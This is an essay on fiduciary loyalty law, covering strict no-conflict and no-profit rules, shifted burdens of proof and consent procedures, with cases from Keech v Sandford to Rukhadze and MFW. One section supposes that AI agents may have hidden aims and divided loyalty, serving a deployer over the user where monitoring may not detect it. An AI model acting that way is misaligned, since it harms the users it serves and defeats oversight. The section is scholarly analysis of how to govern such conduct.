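# Loyalty rules that do not depend on proving motive, in fiduciary law and for AI systems

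## What is a duty of loyalty, and why is it hard to prove a breach?

A fiduciary is someone with discretionary power over another person's affairs who must use it for that person. Trustees, company directors, solicitors and many agents are fiduciaries. The person they act for is called the principal or, in a trust, the beneficiary. Unlike an ordinary party to a contract, a fiduciary owes a duty of loyalty, which is a duty to act for the principal and not for oneself or a third party. English judges have strictly enforced parts of this duty since at least the 1720s, and American courts adopted the English trust rules early in the nineteenth century.

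Under much of the law of loyalty, a court can make a trustee give back a house or a profit without deciding whether she meant to cheat anybody, partly because judges long ago feared that they would often be unable to find out. Legal scholars have begun to apply the same law to AI systems that act on people's behalf, whose aims nobody can yet check reliably.

### Trustees, directors and agents

The trustee is the model for all other fiduciaries. In the simplest trust, an owner transfers property to a trustee, who holds and manages it for a beneficiary on the terms of a trust deed, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025). The trustee controls the property but has no share in the benefit. Judges extended the trustee's duties by analogy to other people who control what is not theirs. Directors run a company's business and are its fiduciaries, so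 a director who diverts a deal from the company to himself must hand over the profit, as the court confirmed in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). Agents, who act for a principal in dealings with outsiders, are often fiduciaries too, though the extent of their duty depends on the contract and the trade. An estate agent, for example, may act for rival sellers and keep each one's information from the others.

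Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, argue that the danger common to fiduciary relationships is the fiduciary's discretion, which leaves the beneficiary open to predation. But power over a person who depends on you does not make you that person's fiduciary. In *Hopcraft*, customers had bought cars on credit that the dealers arranged, and the lenders had paid the dealers a commission. Some customers did not know about the commission, and others had papers saying only that the dealer might receive one, without stating an amount. The customers argued that a dealer who picks out a loan for a customer owes that customer loyalty. The lenders' lawyers compared the dealer to a wine waiter who recommends a bottle as the perfect match for the food. The diner may rely on the waiter, but everyone understands that he still works for the restaurant. The UK Supreme Court rejected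 the customers' argument, holding that fiduciary duties arise when someone takes on responsibility to act exclusively on another's behalf, which a dealer trying to sell a car has plainly not done.

The test is objective. A person who accepts a role of this kind owes the duties that come with it, even if she has never thought about them.

### Loyalty and care

Fiduciaries usually also owe a duty of care, which requires them to act with reasonable skill and diligence. Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching materials on American company law, distinguishes the two duties, as a first approximation, by associating care with simple mistakes and loyalty with conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest arises when a decision-maker has an interest that could bias a decision owed to the principal. A trustee who forgets to insure the trust's house has been careless. If she insures it through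 her own brokerage at twice the going rate, her loyalty is in question even if she completes the paperwork diligently.

Carelessness and disloyalty can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both may leave the principal with the same loss. In *Bristol & West Building Society v Mothew*, a leading English case, a solicitor acted both for a couple buying a house and for the building society that had offered to lend them most of the price. He admitted that he had negligently failed to tell the society certain facts. The society also accused him of a breach of trust, but the Court of Appeal rejected that claim because negligence alone is not disloyalty.

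In *Birmingham Midshires Building Society v Infields*, also reported in Estates Gazette, a solicitor had assumed that a borrower had the lender's consent to let out a flat. The judge thought the assumption foolish but honest, so the lender failed to establish a breach of fiduciary duty, which required proof that the solicitor had intentionally preferred the borrower's interests to the lender's. In another solicitor's case covered by Estates Gazette, the court eased the requirement somewhat. The claimants did not have to show bad faith, but they did have to show that the solicitor withheld the information on purpose, so the claim still depended on the solicitor's state of mind.

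### A trustee buys the house

Suppose a father dies and leaves his house to a family friend as trustee, to hold for his two children until they are grown. The trust deed allows her to sell the house but contains nothing about her buying it. Three years later she buys it herself for 300,000 without first asking the children or a court. When the children find out, she says the price was fair.

If a court could act only after finding that she had really been disloyal, it would want to know why she sold the house to herself. As trustee she should have wanted the highest price, but as buyer she had reason to want the lowest. She may have sold because the roof was failing and the trust had no money for repairs, or because she had wanted the house for years. Both may be true, and she may not be sure herself which reason moved her.

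The court would also want to know what she knew about the value. If a neighbour had told her that a developer was buying up the street, 300,000 could look too low. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) quotes a standard American treatise on the problem that a trustee may have had private information about values and the beneficiary cannot prove that the trustee had it.

It is also hard to prove what an independent trustee would have done. Such a trustee might have kept the house, repaired it first, or advertised it and waited. There is no record of these alternatives because the trustee's own choices kept them from happening. Suppose competent valuers would put the house anywhere between 290,000 and 340,000, and the trustee paid 300,000. An expert witness could truthfully call that price fair. But a trustee bargaining hard with a stranger might have got 330,000, and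 in that case the trustee's purchase left the children 30,000 worse off. Only the trustee, who was on both sides of the sale, knows how hard the trust bargained.

The trustee also controls most of the other evidence. She chose the date and the valuer, if there was one, wrote up the accounts, and decided which letters to keep. The children know little beyond the price. Langbein traces judges' concern about this to Lord Hardwicke, who observed in 1747 that a trustee has the power to conceal a fraud, and to Chancellor Kent of New York, who wrote in 1816 that there might be fraud the beneficiary could not prove.

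Court procedure at the time made a breach even harder to prove. The English Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, took its evidence on paper. Witnesses answered written questions only once, and lawyers had to draft those questions before they knew the answers. Lawyers did not cross-examine witnesses in front of a judge.

Langbein thinks the old fear has largely lost its basis. Today the children's lawyers could demand the trustee's documents and question her in court. She has a duty to keep clear accounts, and courts would hold any gaps in them against her. Modern trust law also requires trustees to tell beneficiaries much more without being asked. He also cites a 1967 English Court of Appeal decision in which the court remarked that judges almost daily find out what parties knew and intended.

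Langbein is persuasive about documents. A professional trust company with an investment committee leaves a long paper trail, and a trustee who knows that is less likely to breach the duty. But he concedes that records designed for routine business will not catch every irregularity, and that the improvements have affected amateur trustees less than professional ones. The trustee in the house example is an amateur. Her duty to disclose can bring out the valuation she commissioned, but it is of little use for proving a remark made over a garden fence, and it cannot show what offers would have come in if she had advertised. Less evidence is missing than in Hardwicke's day, but for a family trust much still is.

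Some scholars think that courts should not look for a motive at all. Stephen Smith (2016), in *The Deed Not the Motive*, argues that loyalty as a matter of motive is not the law's concern, and that in most fiduciary relationships a person could not act loyally or disloyally in that sense even if she wanted to. He was answering Lionel Smith, who had argued that motive is important. Lionel Smith replied in *The Cough Drops on Loyalty* that acting for others is a distinct domain, which lawyers cannot understand with only the tools they use for people acting for themselves. If Stephen Smith is right, nothing is lost when a rule ignores motive. But if motive is part of what makes disloyalty wrong, such rules substitute for a finding that courts would rather make and often cannot.

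### Rules that do without the proof

A prophylactic rule forbids or regulates a risky situation so that nobody has to prove the wrong it might lead to. To enforce a speed limit, for example, the police do not have to show that a particular driver was endangering anyone. Stephen Smith classes the rule against fiduciary conflicts of interest as a duty of this type, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *Fiduciary Duties Under English Law*, notes that English courts have used the word "prophylactic" for their strict approach to fiduciaries. Prophylactic rules fall roughly into three families, and the sale of the house would go differently under each.

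One is an outright ban, which Massachusetts has adopted. Under *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 802*, if a trustee buys trust property for her own account, a beneficiary can undo the purchase unless the trust's terms authorised it, a court approved it or another listed exception applies. The children would have to show that the trustee bought the house and that no exception covered her. Whether 300,000 was a fair price would not matter.

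Another family of rules lets the fiduciary defend the deal but shifts the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence does not settle a question. Delaware, whose courts decide much of American company law, is the best-known example. Open Casebook's commentary on *Guth v. Loft*, an early and much-cited decision, explains that a fiduciary with a conflict of interest must prove that he acted in the utmost good faith or, in current language, with entire fairness. In the house example, the evidence probably cannot settle whether the trust could have got 330,000, so the children lose if they carry the burden and the trustee loses if she does.

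The remaining family of rules requires disclosure and consent. The trustee tells the children that she wants the house, tells them everything she knows that bears on its value, and goes ahead only if they agree. The UK Supreme Court held in *Hopcraft* that a fiduciary may keep a payment for himself only if he discloses all the material facts and the principal then consents. A warning that he may receive a commission is not enough.

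In practice the three approaches overlap. *Duty of Loyalty*, a textbook chapter from the legal-education publisher CALI, explains that a trustee who engages in self-dealing, meaning she is in effect on both sides of a transaction, can escape liability by proving that the beneficiaries consented after full disclosure, but the deal must still be fair and reasonable. All three approaches shift the focus from what the trustee was thinking to facts that an outsider has some hope of checking, such as whose name is on the deed of sale or what the letter to the children contained.

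### The parallel with AI systems

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as buying goods or editing code, with little step-by-step direction. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells one to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent must choose how to trade, what to report back and whether to pass work on to other agents. Like the children, the user sees the result and little of what else the agent could have done. Inspecting the software does not help much, because engineers do not write a model's aims into its code. They train the model by adjusting an enormous number of numerical values until its behaviour scores well on the training tasks. Kolt finds that these systems raise problems familiar from agency law, namely unequal information, discretionary authority and doubtful loyalty. He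 also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make opaque decisions at great speed.

An AI system may also have several principals at once: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that offers it to users, and the user. The UK Supreme Court said in *Hopcraft* that a trustee who must choose which of several beneficiaries to pay is loyal to all of them if she decides impartially and has no interest of her own in the outcome. But a shop that deploys a shopping assistant does have an interest in what the customer buys, and the customer may not know what instructions the shop gave the assistant. Applying the prophylactic rules to such a system is a proposal to test, not settled doctrine. The American restatement of agency law that Kolt cites defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under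 the principal's control, and it is unclear what would count as agreement by a machine. It is also unclear what fact, like the name on the deed of sale, would let an outsider detect a machine's conflict of interest without looking inside the machine.

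## How can a rule ban disloyalty without proving it?

Judges built the strict loyalty rules around facts that documents can show, so a trustee's name on the deed of sale is enough to undo her purchase of trust property. English law has two such rules. Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary must not act where her own interest may conflict with her duty, unless she has consent. Under the no-profit rule, she must hand over any unauthorised profit from her position. American trust law relies heavily on the closely related no-further-inquiry rule, which lets a beneficiary undo a self-dealing transaction regardless of whether it was fair.

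### Acting in a conflict

The classic statement of the no-conflict rule comes from *Aberdeen Railway Co v Blaikie Brothers* (1854). The company had ordered iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails in place, from a firm in which the chairman of its board was a partner. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let the firm enforce the contract. Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule*, quotes Lord Cranworth's reasoning that the chairman's duty was to buy at the lowest possible price, while his interest as a partner was to sell at the highest. Nobody had to show that he had acted on that interest, and the contract would have been unenforceable even at a fair price.

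Lord Cranworth's rule covered any interest that "possibly may conflict" with the fiduciary's duty. Read literally, that would include almost every fiduciary, since one can imagine a conflict in any situation. In 1966 Lord Upjohn narrowed the rule to cases where a reasonable person who knew the facts would see a real possibility of conflict. He dissented from the result, but later English courts have adopted his test.

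In the house example, the children have to show that the friend was their father's trustee and that she bought the house from the trust. She then has to show that she had permission. Her good faith, the valuer's opinion and the state of the roof are irrelevant, and the children do not have to show that they lost anything.

The usual remedy is rescission, which undoes the transaction, so the house goes back to the trust and the trustee gets back her 300,000. The sale is voidable, not void, so it stands unless the children choose to challenge it. If the house is soon worth only 250,000, they can keep the 300,000 and leave her with the house. The trustee therefore bears the loss if the price falls and may lose the gain if it rises.

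American trust law reaches the same result by statute. The Uniform Trust Code is a model law that most American states have enacted with local changes, and the Massachusetts ban on trustees' purchases is one version of its section 802. Vermont's version first requires trustees to administer the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries", then states the same ban. The rule is called "no-further-inquiry" because the judge inquires no further once the beneficiary has proved self-dealing and the trustee has failed to prove an exception.

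The full ban in Section 802 applies when the trustee herself is the buyer. The model code is a little less strict about transactions that a conflict affects less directly. If the trustee had sold the house to her husband, the code would presume a conflict, but she could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the marriage had not affected the sale. In practice, she would need evidence of a fair price and an ordinary selling process.

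### Keeping a profit

Suppose the trustee resells the house for 360,000. If the new buyer paid in good faith and knew nothing of the breach, the children normally cannot take the house back from him, because section 802 preserves the rights of outsiders who deal with a trustee. They can still claim the 60,000 profit from the trustee. Before the resale goes through, they could instead rescind her purchase, recover the house for 300,000 and let the trust sell it. Neither remedy requires evidence of why she bought the house. Under Illinois's version of section 802, if a beneficiary rescinds a trustee's purchase, the trustee must also give the trust any profit she made from it.

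English law calls this remedy an account of profits, and lawyers often trace it to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, and the trustee took the new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, found no fraud, and he conceded that the result might seem hard on the trustee, who was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits made since the renewal.

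Because the landlord had refused to lease to the trust, the child had apparently lost nothing. Lord King thought the reason for strictness too obvious to spell out. Lord Leggatt, whose account of the case Wilde reproduces, explained in 2025 that a trustee who may take the lease whenever the landlord refuses the trust has a reason to arrange the refusal, or at least not to argue hard against it. A court would have trouble detecting this, since the evidence would be a conversation between the trustee and the landlord.

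Under the no-profit rule, the claimant must prove that the defendant was a fiduciary and made a gain from his position. The court then orders him to pay over the gain, whether or not the principal lost anything. Alternatively, the principal can ask the court to declare that the defendant holds the gain on trust, which helps if he has already reinvested it. If the trustee put her 60,000 into shares that doubled, the children could claim the shares. A principal whose loss was larger than the gain may prefer compensation. The principal may have to choose among these remedies.

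The House of Lords applied the rule strictly in two cases to people whose honesty it accepted. In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), Regal owned a cinema, wanted leases of two more, and set up a subsidiary to take them. The landlord insisted that the subsidiary have £5,000 of paid-up capital unless the directors guaranteed the rent. Regal could afford only £2,000, and the directors did not want to give guarantees, so four of them bought 500 shares each at £1 and other investors took the remaining 1,000. Within weeks they all sold at a profit of a little over £2 16s a share. Regal, by then under new owners, sued, and each of the four directors had to pay it about £1,400. The new owners in effect got back part of the price they had agreed for the business.

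The Court of Appeal's *Recovery Partners GP Limited & Anor. v Irakli Rukhadze & Ors* (2023) quotes Lord Russell's explanation of why the directors were liable. They had to pay simply because they had made a profit through their office. It did not matter whether they had acted honestly, whether the company could have had the profit itself, or whether it ended up better or worse off.

The House of Lords' 1966 decision in *Boardman v Phipps* was even harder on the defendants. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a textile company that was doing badly. Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of its beneficiaries, decided to take control of the company to improve it. The trust had no power to buy more shares, and its managing trustee did not want to, so the two men bought nearly all the rest with their own money, using information that Boardman had gained while acting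 for the trust. The trust gained about £47,000 on its holding, and the two men made about £75,000. Another beneficiary, John Phipps, sued, and the judges held by three votes to two that Boardman and Tom Phipps had to account to him for his share of their profit, less a generous payment for their work.

The defendants in *Boardman* lost even though they had acted honestly, risked their own money, and made the trust richer than it would otherwise have been. Wilde lists all of these as matters that the case established to be irrelevant to liability. Wilde also notes that the judgments never settled whether the fault lay in the conflict, the profit, or both. Some textbooks treat the no-profit rule as a branch of the no-conflict rule, and others treat it as a separate rule. Most cases come out the same way on either view, because a fiduciary who profits from her position nearly always had a conflict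 when she did so.

### Rukhadze and the profit that would have come anyway

In 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a direct challenge to *Regal* and *Boardman* in *Rukhadze*. The case began when Badri Patarkatsishvili, a Georgian billionaire, died in 2008. His assets were scattered across several countries in structures that his family did not control. Salford, a company owned by Eugene Jaffe, began work to recover them while it negotiated a contract with the family. Irakli Rukhadze led the work from a London office with Igor Alexeev, and Benjamin Marson was the chief lawyer. All three owed fiduciary duties to Salford or to the two firms through which it worked.

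Jaffe and Rukhadze fell out. On 25 May 2011 the family told Jaffe that it no longer wanted to work with him or his companies, and Rukhadze and Alexeev resigned the next day. The three men carried on the work for the family, and in 2012 signed an agreement that gave them a share of the recoveries once the total passed $500 million. They worked extremely hard, passed the threshold, and settled with the family in 2018 for cash and assets. Jaffe's side had reserved its rights two days after the split but did not sue until 2016.

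In its summary, the Supreme Court says that the three diverted the opportunity. The trial judge's findings, as the Court of Appeal recounts them, were narrower. She found that the opportunity belonged entirely to Salford, but she could not find that the defendants had caused the family to drop Salford. Their breach was to let the family know, before resigning, that they would do the work if it got rid of Salford, and to prepare for that work while they were still supposed to be helping Salford win the contract. She found that they had resigned in bad faith, but made no finding of dishonesty. If they had done none of this before resigning, they would have been free to take the business.

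That last point was the basis of the appeal. The defendants asked the court to add a "but for" test, under which a fiduciary would keep any profit she would have made even without a breach. They said they could have resigned earlier and earned the same money, so they should hand over nothing. As a fallback, they asked to keep half. Jaffe had talked of giving Rukhadze's team 40 per cent, later 46 and then perhaps 50, and the judge thought a split of around half would most likely have followed if everybody had stayed loyal. The defendants accepted that the court would have to depart from *Regal* and *Boardman* to rule in their favour.

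All seven justices refused. Lord Briggs, with whom three others agreed, said that a profit made from a fiduciary position belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it. On this view, handing it over is part of the fiduciary's job, not a penalty for another wrong. Lord Burrows, who did not share this view, compared the duty to hand over the profit with a debt. A court enforcing a debt does not need to ask what would have happened if the debtor had behaved better.

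Lord Briggs also relied on deterrence, because the certainty of having to give up the profit is, after loyalty itself, the main thing that keeps fiduciaries out of conflicts. Under a "but for" test, a fiduciary could take the opportunity in secret and work out afterwards how she might have got it honestly. He did not think the defendants had shown that the existing rule was out of step with modern business, and he found neither a compelling divergence from other common-law countries nor an academic consensus for change.

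The majority still needed a way to identify which profits come from the position. Under Lord Briggs's test, the court asks whether the profit owed its existence to a significant extent to property, information or some other advantage that the fiduciary had through her role, or to something she did, while still a fiduciary, that the no-conflict rule barred. The court looks at what happened, not at what might have happened. Wilde complains that the test is shape-shifting and, on Lord Briggs's own account, does not apply in every case.

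*Warman International v Dwyer* (1995), an Australian decision that the Court of Appeal discusses, suggests how hard it is to keep hypotheticals out altogether. A senior employee of a gearbox distributor left to join a rival venture half owned by the manufacturer. The High Court of Australia made him account for only two years' profits, partly because the old distributorship would probably have lasted only one more year. The Court of Appeal sees no departure from settled principle in this. But the Australian court still estimated what would have happened without the breach, if only to decide how long its effects lasted.

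The other three justices in *Rukhadze* reached the majority's result by different reasoning. Lord Leggatt thought the name "no-profit rule" misleading. In his view, fiduciaries have a duty not to use the principal's property, information or opportunities for themselves, and deciding which profits resulted from a breach already involves a "but for" test. He said the test did not help the defendants, because one should change only the wrongful conduct when applying it, and if they had resigned and then left the opportunity alone, they would have earned nothing from it. Lord Burrows treated the account as a remedy for a wrong, but held that the causal test ignores profits the defendant might have made lawfully. Lady Rose pointed out that Parliament had recently put the directors' rules into the Companies Act 2006, and thought such a far-reaching change was a matter for the legislature.

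The defendants' arguments and Lord Leggatt's answer use three different imaginary histories. The defendants keep everything if they resign early and compete, about half if they stay and share the profits, and nothing if they resign and leave the opportunity alone. Well over $100 million thus depended on the choice of history, and a court that adopted the test would first have to defend that choice.

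Wilde nevertheless thinks that the court passed over the defendants' better argument. He distinguishes a fiduciary who says she could have made the profit lawfully from one who proves she probably would have. He agrees that the court should ignore the first claim, just as it should ignore a man charged with assault who points out that he might have left his partner a week earlier. The defendants' claim to half the profits was of the second kind, and he argues that perhaps it should have succeeded. They would still have lost about $90 million, which he thinks is enough of a deterrent.

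*Rukhadze* is a good case for Wilde's argument, since the judge had heard weeks of evidence and did form a view about the likely split. But if courts allowed for that split, the next fiduciary would know that she could take an opportunity, say nothing and, if caught, keep whatever share a court thinks she would have negotiated, so she would lose little by not asking. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note on the case in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, defends the strict rule because it gives fiduciaries a reason to disclose fully and obtain consent. The note calls the result obvious and interprets the trial judge's findings to mean that the defendants would have lost even under a "but for" test.

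### Payment for the work

The trial judge let the defendants keep 25 per cent of the profits as an equitable allowance, a payment that a court may make to disloyal fiduciaries for their work and skill. According to the Court of Appeal, her order, made after a further ruling on the value of one asset, capped the total recoverable from all the defendants at $129,576,750 plus interest. Wilde gives the award as $134 million, but the order has the lower figure. If the cap represents the remaining three quarters of the profits, total profits were about $173 million and the defendants kept about $43 million.

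The percentage was a matter of judgment. The defendants had offered no expert evidence of the market cost of their services, and the claimants argued that the defendants should therefore get no allowance. The judge thought that too harsh, since somebody would have had to do the work and the recoveries would have been somewhat lower without the defendants. She looked at what members of the team and another person had expected to earn, concluded that the services were worth tens of millions, and set the allowance at a quarter. Both sides appealed, and the Court of Appeal upheld her figure. It explained that a 50 per cent allowance would have given the defendants everything they could have earned by staying loyal, so they would have had nothing to lose by a breach.

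A court can find a fiduciary liable without looking into her reasons, but may have to look into them when deciding how much she keeps. The Court of Appeal held that denying payment is more unfair to a fiduciary whose breach was honest and well meant than to a dishonest one, and that there is less need to deter honest breaches. Boardman received payment on a liberal scale because of his conduct. The managers of the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan, who had used their influence to sign him on poor terms, received something for promoting him, but less than they could have earned from a properly advised client. Lord Burrows would ordinarily allow no payment for a deliberate or cynical breach.

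This makes the allowance the least predictable part of the law. Lord Briggs accepted that it is discretionary and uncertain, and thought the uncertainty adds to the deterrent. *Accounting for Profits* questions this and describes the 25 per cent as generous, but the Supreme Court never reviewed the figure because it refused the claimants permission to appeal on the point. Later courts have kept the two stages separate. In a case reported in the Solicitors Journal's *Fisher v Dinwoodie*, the judge held that fees a fiduciary drew in breach of duty count as profits even if he did real work for them, and that the work should be recognised through the allowance.

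If the trustee who resold the house had first spent 15,000 on a new roof, a court would normally deduct that expense and order her to pay 45,000. The judge would decide whether to also allow her anything for the weekends she spent supervising the roofers, and at that stage may well ask whether she had heard about the developer.

### Ways out

The strict rules apply only to what a fiduciary does without authority, and section 802 sets out several ways to obtain it. The person who creates the trust can give permission in the deed. If the children's father had written that his friend might buy the house at an independent valuation, she could have done so despite the ban. The code also exempts contracts a trustee made before she became, or expected to become, trustee. If the father had agreed to sell her the house while he was alive, she could have completed the purchase after his death.

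The principal's informed consent is a second route, and it has its own rules about what the fiduciary must disclose. Lord Russell remarked in *Regal* that the directors could have protected themselves by asking the company's shareholders to approve the share purchase. The company's solicitor, who had also bought 500 of the shares, kept his profit because the board had agreed to his purchase. In the house example, a trustee who wants to buy may be unable to get consent, because children who are under age cannot give a binding agreement.

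The trustee could instead apply to a court before she buys. The judge can then look at a valuation, or require her to advertise, while other buyers are still available. Under Maine's version, the court may appoint a special fiduciary, an independent person who decides on the transaction in the trustee's place. The trustee would then be only a buyer, and somebody with no interest in a low price would decide whether to sell her the house.

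A beneficiary can also lose the right to complain by waiting. Colorado's version protects a transaction that nobody challenges in court within a set time. English judges consider whether the delay made the claim unfair. In a Victorian case about a mining partnership, the claimants let their former partners run a risky mine for nine years before asking for the profits, and the court rejected their claim. The *Rukhadze* defendants argued that Jaffe had also waited five years while they took the risk. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the family were billionaires who were certain to recover a substantial amount, and Jaffe had reasonable grounds to wait.

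Some conflicts are so ordinary that the statute permits them without anyone's consent. A trustee who pays herself out of the trust is plainly self-dealing, and the old English rule allowed her no pay unless the deed provided for it. The model code lets her take reasonable compensation. It also lets a bank that serves as trustee deposit the trust's cash with itself. The bank then borrows from the trust at a rate it sets, but sending every small balance to a competitor would be inconvenient for everyone. Both permissions apply only if the arrangement is fair to the beneficiaries. A beneficiary who thinks the bank pays too little interest therefore has to argue about the rate, whereas the children whose trustee buys the house can rely on the ban without arguing about whether the sale was fair.

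## When does the law accept a shifted burden of proof or disclosure instead of a ban?

American company directors once worked under the same ban as trustees. As late as 1886, New York's highest court applied it to the directors of a railway, in a judgment Langbein cites as an example of judges boasting about their inflexibility. Company law later replaced the ban with regulation of conflicts. A director today may sell his company a warehouse if the right people approve the sale after learning of his interest, or if he can show that it was fair.

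Under the original section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, enacted in 1967, a contract between a company and one of its directors was not void or voidable solely because of the conflict if the shareholders or disinterested directors had approved it in good faith, knowing the material facts, or if it was fair to the company. Open Casebook describes the section as codifying what Delaware's judges already did. The word "solely" left judges free to examine the fairness of a deal that had the necessary approvals.

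Langbein gives three reasons why companies and trusts have different rules: mutual advantage, the presence of several fiduciaries, and exit. A company trades every day, and the people who know its business best often own other firms in the same trade, so dealing with them can benefit both sides. The railway chairman's firm may have been the cheapest supplier of iron chairs for miles around, whereas a trust that owns one house seldom needs to sell it to the trustee. A company also has a board, so a director with an interest can leave the room while the others decide, but a sole trustee has no colleagues who can decide instead. Finally, a shareholder in a listed company who distrusts the directors can sell his shares the same day, while the children in the house example must keep their trustee until they grow up or persuade a court to remove her.

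These reasons are much weaker when the person with the conflict is a controlling shareholder, someone with enough votes to dominate the company. The controller chooses the directors who are left to decide on the deal. The other shareholders can still sell, but the price will already be lower if buyers expect the controller to take advantage of them. Delaware courts have therefore treated deals with controllers more strictly than deals with ordinary directors, and they worked out most of the law on shifted burdens in cases about controllers.

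### Entire fairness

In most lawsuits about a board's decision, Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors were faithful to their duties, and hardly look at whether the decision was good. Under entire fairness, the strictest standard, the defendant normally has to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The leading case on entire fairness is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.* (1983).

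Signal, a diversified company with $420 million in cash from selling a subsidiary, tried in 1975 to buy control of UOP, an industrial company. Neither company controlled the other at that point, so they bargained. Signal proposed $19 a share, UOP asked for $25, and they agreed on $21, when the shares were trading at just under $14. Signal ended up with 50.5 per cent of UOP's shares.

Three years later, Signal wanted to buy the rest of UOP. It had already made one of its own executives, James Crawford, UOP's president. Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board used UOP's data to study the purchase for Signal, and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal proposed $20 to $21. Crawford called this generous and never asked for more than $21. He hired the investment bank Lehman Brothers, one of whose partners was a UOP director, to give an opinion on whether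 the price was fair. The bank had a few days to do this. Its team arrived at UOP's offices with a draft letter that left the price blank, and someone typed in $21 during the board meeting or just before it. UOP's board accepted the offer that day, less than a week after Signal announced its plans. The Signal representatives on the board abstained, but according to the minutes they would have voted yes.

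Holders of 56 per cent of the minority's shares then voted, and 92 per cent of their votes were in favour, which is not surprising given that the market price had been $14.50. But nobody had told them about the $24 study or how hurriedly Lehman Brothers had worked. The document asking for their votes mentioned "discussions" between Crawford and Signal. An earlier draft had said "negotiations", but the wording changed after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, asked for details.

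The trial judge found the terms fair, and the Supreme Court reversed him. It divided fairness into fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing covers the timing of the deal, who initiated it, how the parties structured and negotiated it, what they disclosed, and how they obtained the approval of directors and shareholders. Fair price covers economic factors such as the company's assets, earnings, market value and prospects. A judge weighs the two together, so a fair price does not automatically excuse unfair dealing.

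Signal failed mainly on fair dealing. A stranger bidding for UOP would not have had to reveal the most it was willing to pay. But directors of UOP had written the study using UOP's information, and they kept the result from the other directors. The $3 difference between $21 and $24 came to roughly $17 million on about 5.7 million minority shares. The court added in a footnote that the outcome could have been entirely different if UOP had appointed a committee of outside directors to bargain with Signal.

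The judges also ruled that a shareholder who sues must first point to specific misconduct or some other reason to question the deal. The controller must then prove that the deal was fair. If a majority of the minority's votes approved it, the burden moves to the shareholder, who must prove that it was unfair. But the controller must show that the voters knew all the material facts, and Signal could not.

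A shifted burden also affects cases that never reach judgment. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that entire fairness depends so much on the facts that judges often cannot dismiss a claim at the outset. The defendant must then pay for further litigation and may face a trial, so a controller may prefer to settle even if the deal was fair.

### The house under a shifted burden

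Langbein wants trust law to adopt a similar approach. He would make the presumption against a conflicted transaction rebuttable, so a trustee could defend it by proving that she entered into it prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest.

The trustee who bought the house for 300,000 would probably fail, because the valuers' estimates do not settle the question of price and she has no advertisement or rival offer as evidence.

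Suppose she had brought in an independent solicitor as a second trustee, he had advertised the house for two months, and she had paid 5,000 more than the best offer. She would have a good chance of keeping the house under Langbein's rule, but under the ban the children could still undo the sale.

Shifting the burden is attractive because the trustee is best placed to create the missing evidence. If she knows she will have to prove fairness, she has a reason to advertise and to keep the offers. The rule is less useful against things she can hide. If a neighbour had told her about the developer, and the advertisement went out before anyone else in the trade knew, she could still produce records of two months on the market and a price above the best bid. The judge would see nothing wrong without learning of the conversation with the neighbour, whereas the ban protects the children even if nobody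 learns of it.

### Committees and votes

In *Weinberger* the judges wrote that Delaware had no "safe harbor" for such divided loyalties, meaning no procedure that, if followed, protects a conflicted transaction from challenge. Company lawyers spent the next three decades trying to obtain one, mostly by using two devices, together or separately. The first is a committee of independent directors that negotiates with the controller on behalf of the other shareholders. The second is a requirement that a majority of the minority shareholders approve the deal.

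In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that an informed vote moves the burden of proof to the shareholder who is suing. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) it held that a well-functioning committee has the same effect. The committee in that case did not qualify, because the controller had threatened a hostile offer at a lower price if the committee refused its current one. A controller who did everything properly still faced a trial about fairness, but had a better chance of winning.

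A controller who used both devices seemed to gain nothing over one who used only one. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation* (2013) notes that lawyers had read *Kahn v. Lynch* this way and that, for almost twenty years, nobody had put the question directly to the state's Supreme Court. In the 2014 *MFW* appeal, that court held that using both devices changes the standard of review from fairness to the business judgment rule, under which the judge can often dismiss the claim at the start.

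The court required the controller to make the deal depend on both approvals. The committee must be independent, free to choose its own advisers, able to reject the deal for good, and careful in negotiating a fair price. The minority's vote must be informed and uncoerced.

The committee and the shareholder vote make up for each other's weaknesses. Thousands of scattered shareholders cannot negotiate, and can only accept or reject what the committee brings them. A committee can negotiate, but its members may be too friendly with the controller or too timid. Timing also matters. If the controller promises the vote at the beginning, the committee can concentrate on price; otherwise, he can offer the vote late in the bargaining in exchange for paying less.

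Under *MFW*, a court asks who approved a deal, what they knew, and whether they could refuse, instead of whether the deal was fair. Company records are enough to answer most of these questions. Independence is harder, because to decide whether a director was independent of the controller, a judge has to consider old friendships, past jobs and hopes of future ones. This brings back the kind of inquiry into motive that the rules were supposed to avoid.

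*MFW* was about a buyout, in which the controller acquires all the shares he does not own. Lawyers disagreed about whether a controller also needed both approvals for other deals, such as selling an asset to the company. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Match Group*, which arose from the 2019 separation of IAC, an internet company, from its dating business. *Del. Supreme Says "Yes, MFW Does Apply Beyond Squeeze-Outs"* (2024), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, recounts that the Court of Chancery had ruled for the defendants in 2022 because it thought they had satisfied *MFW*.

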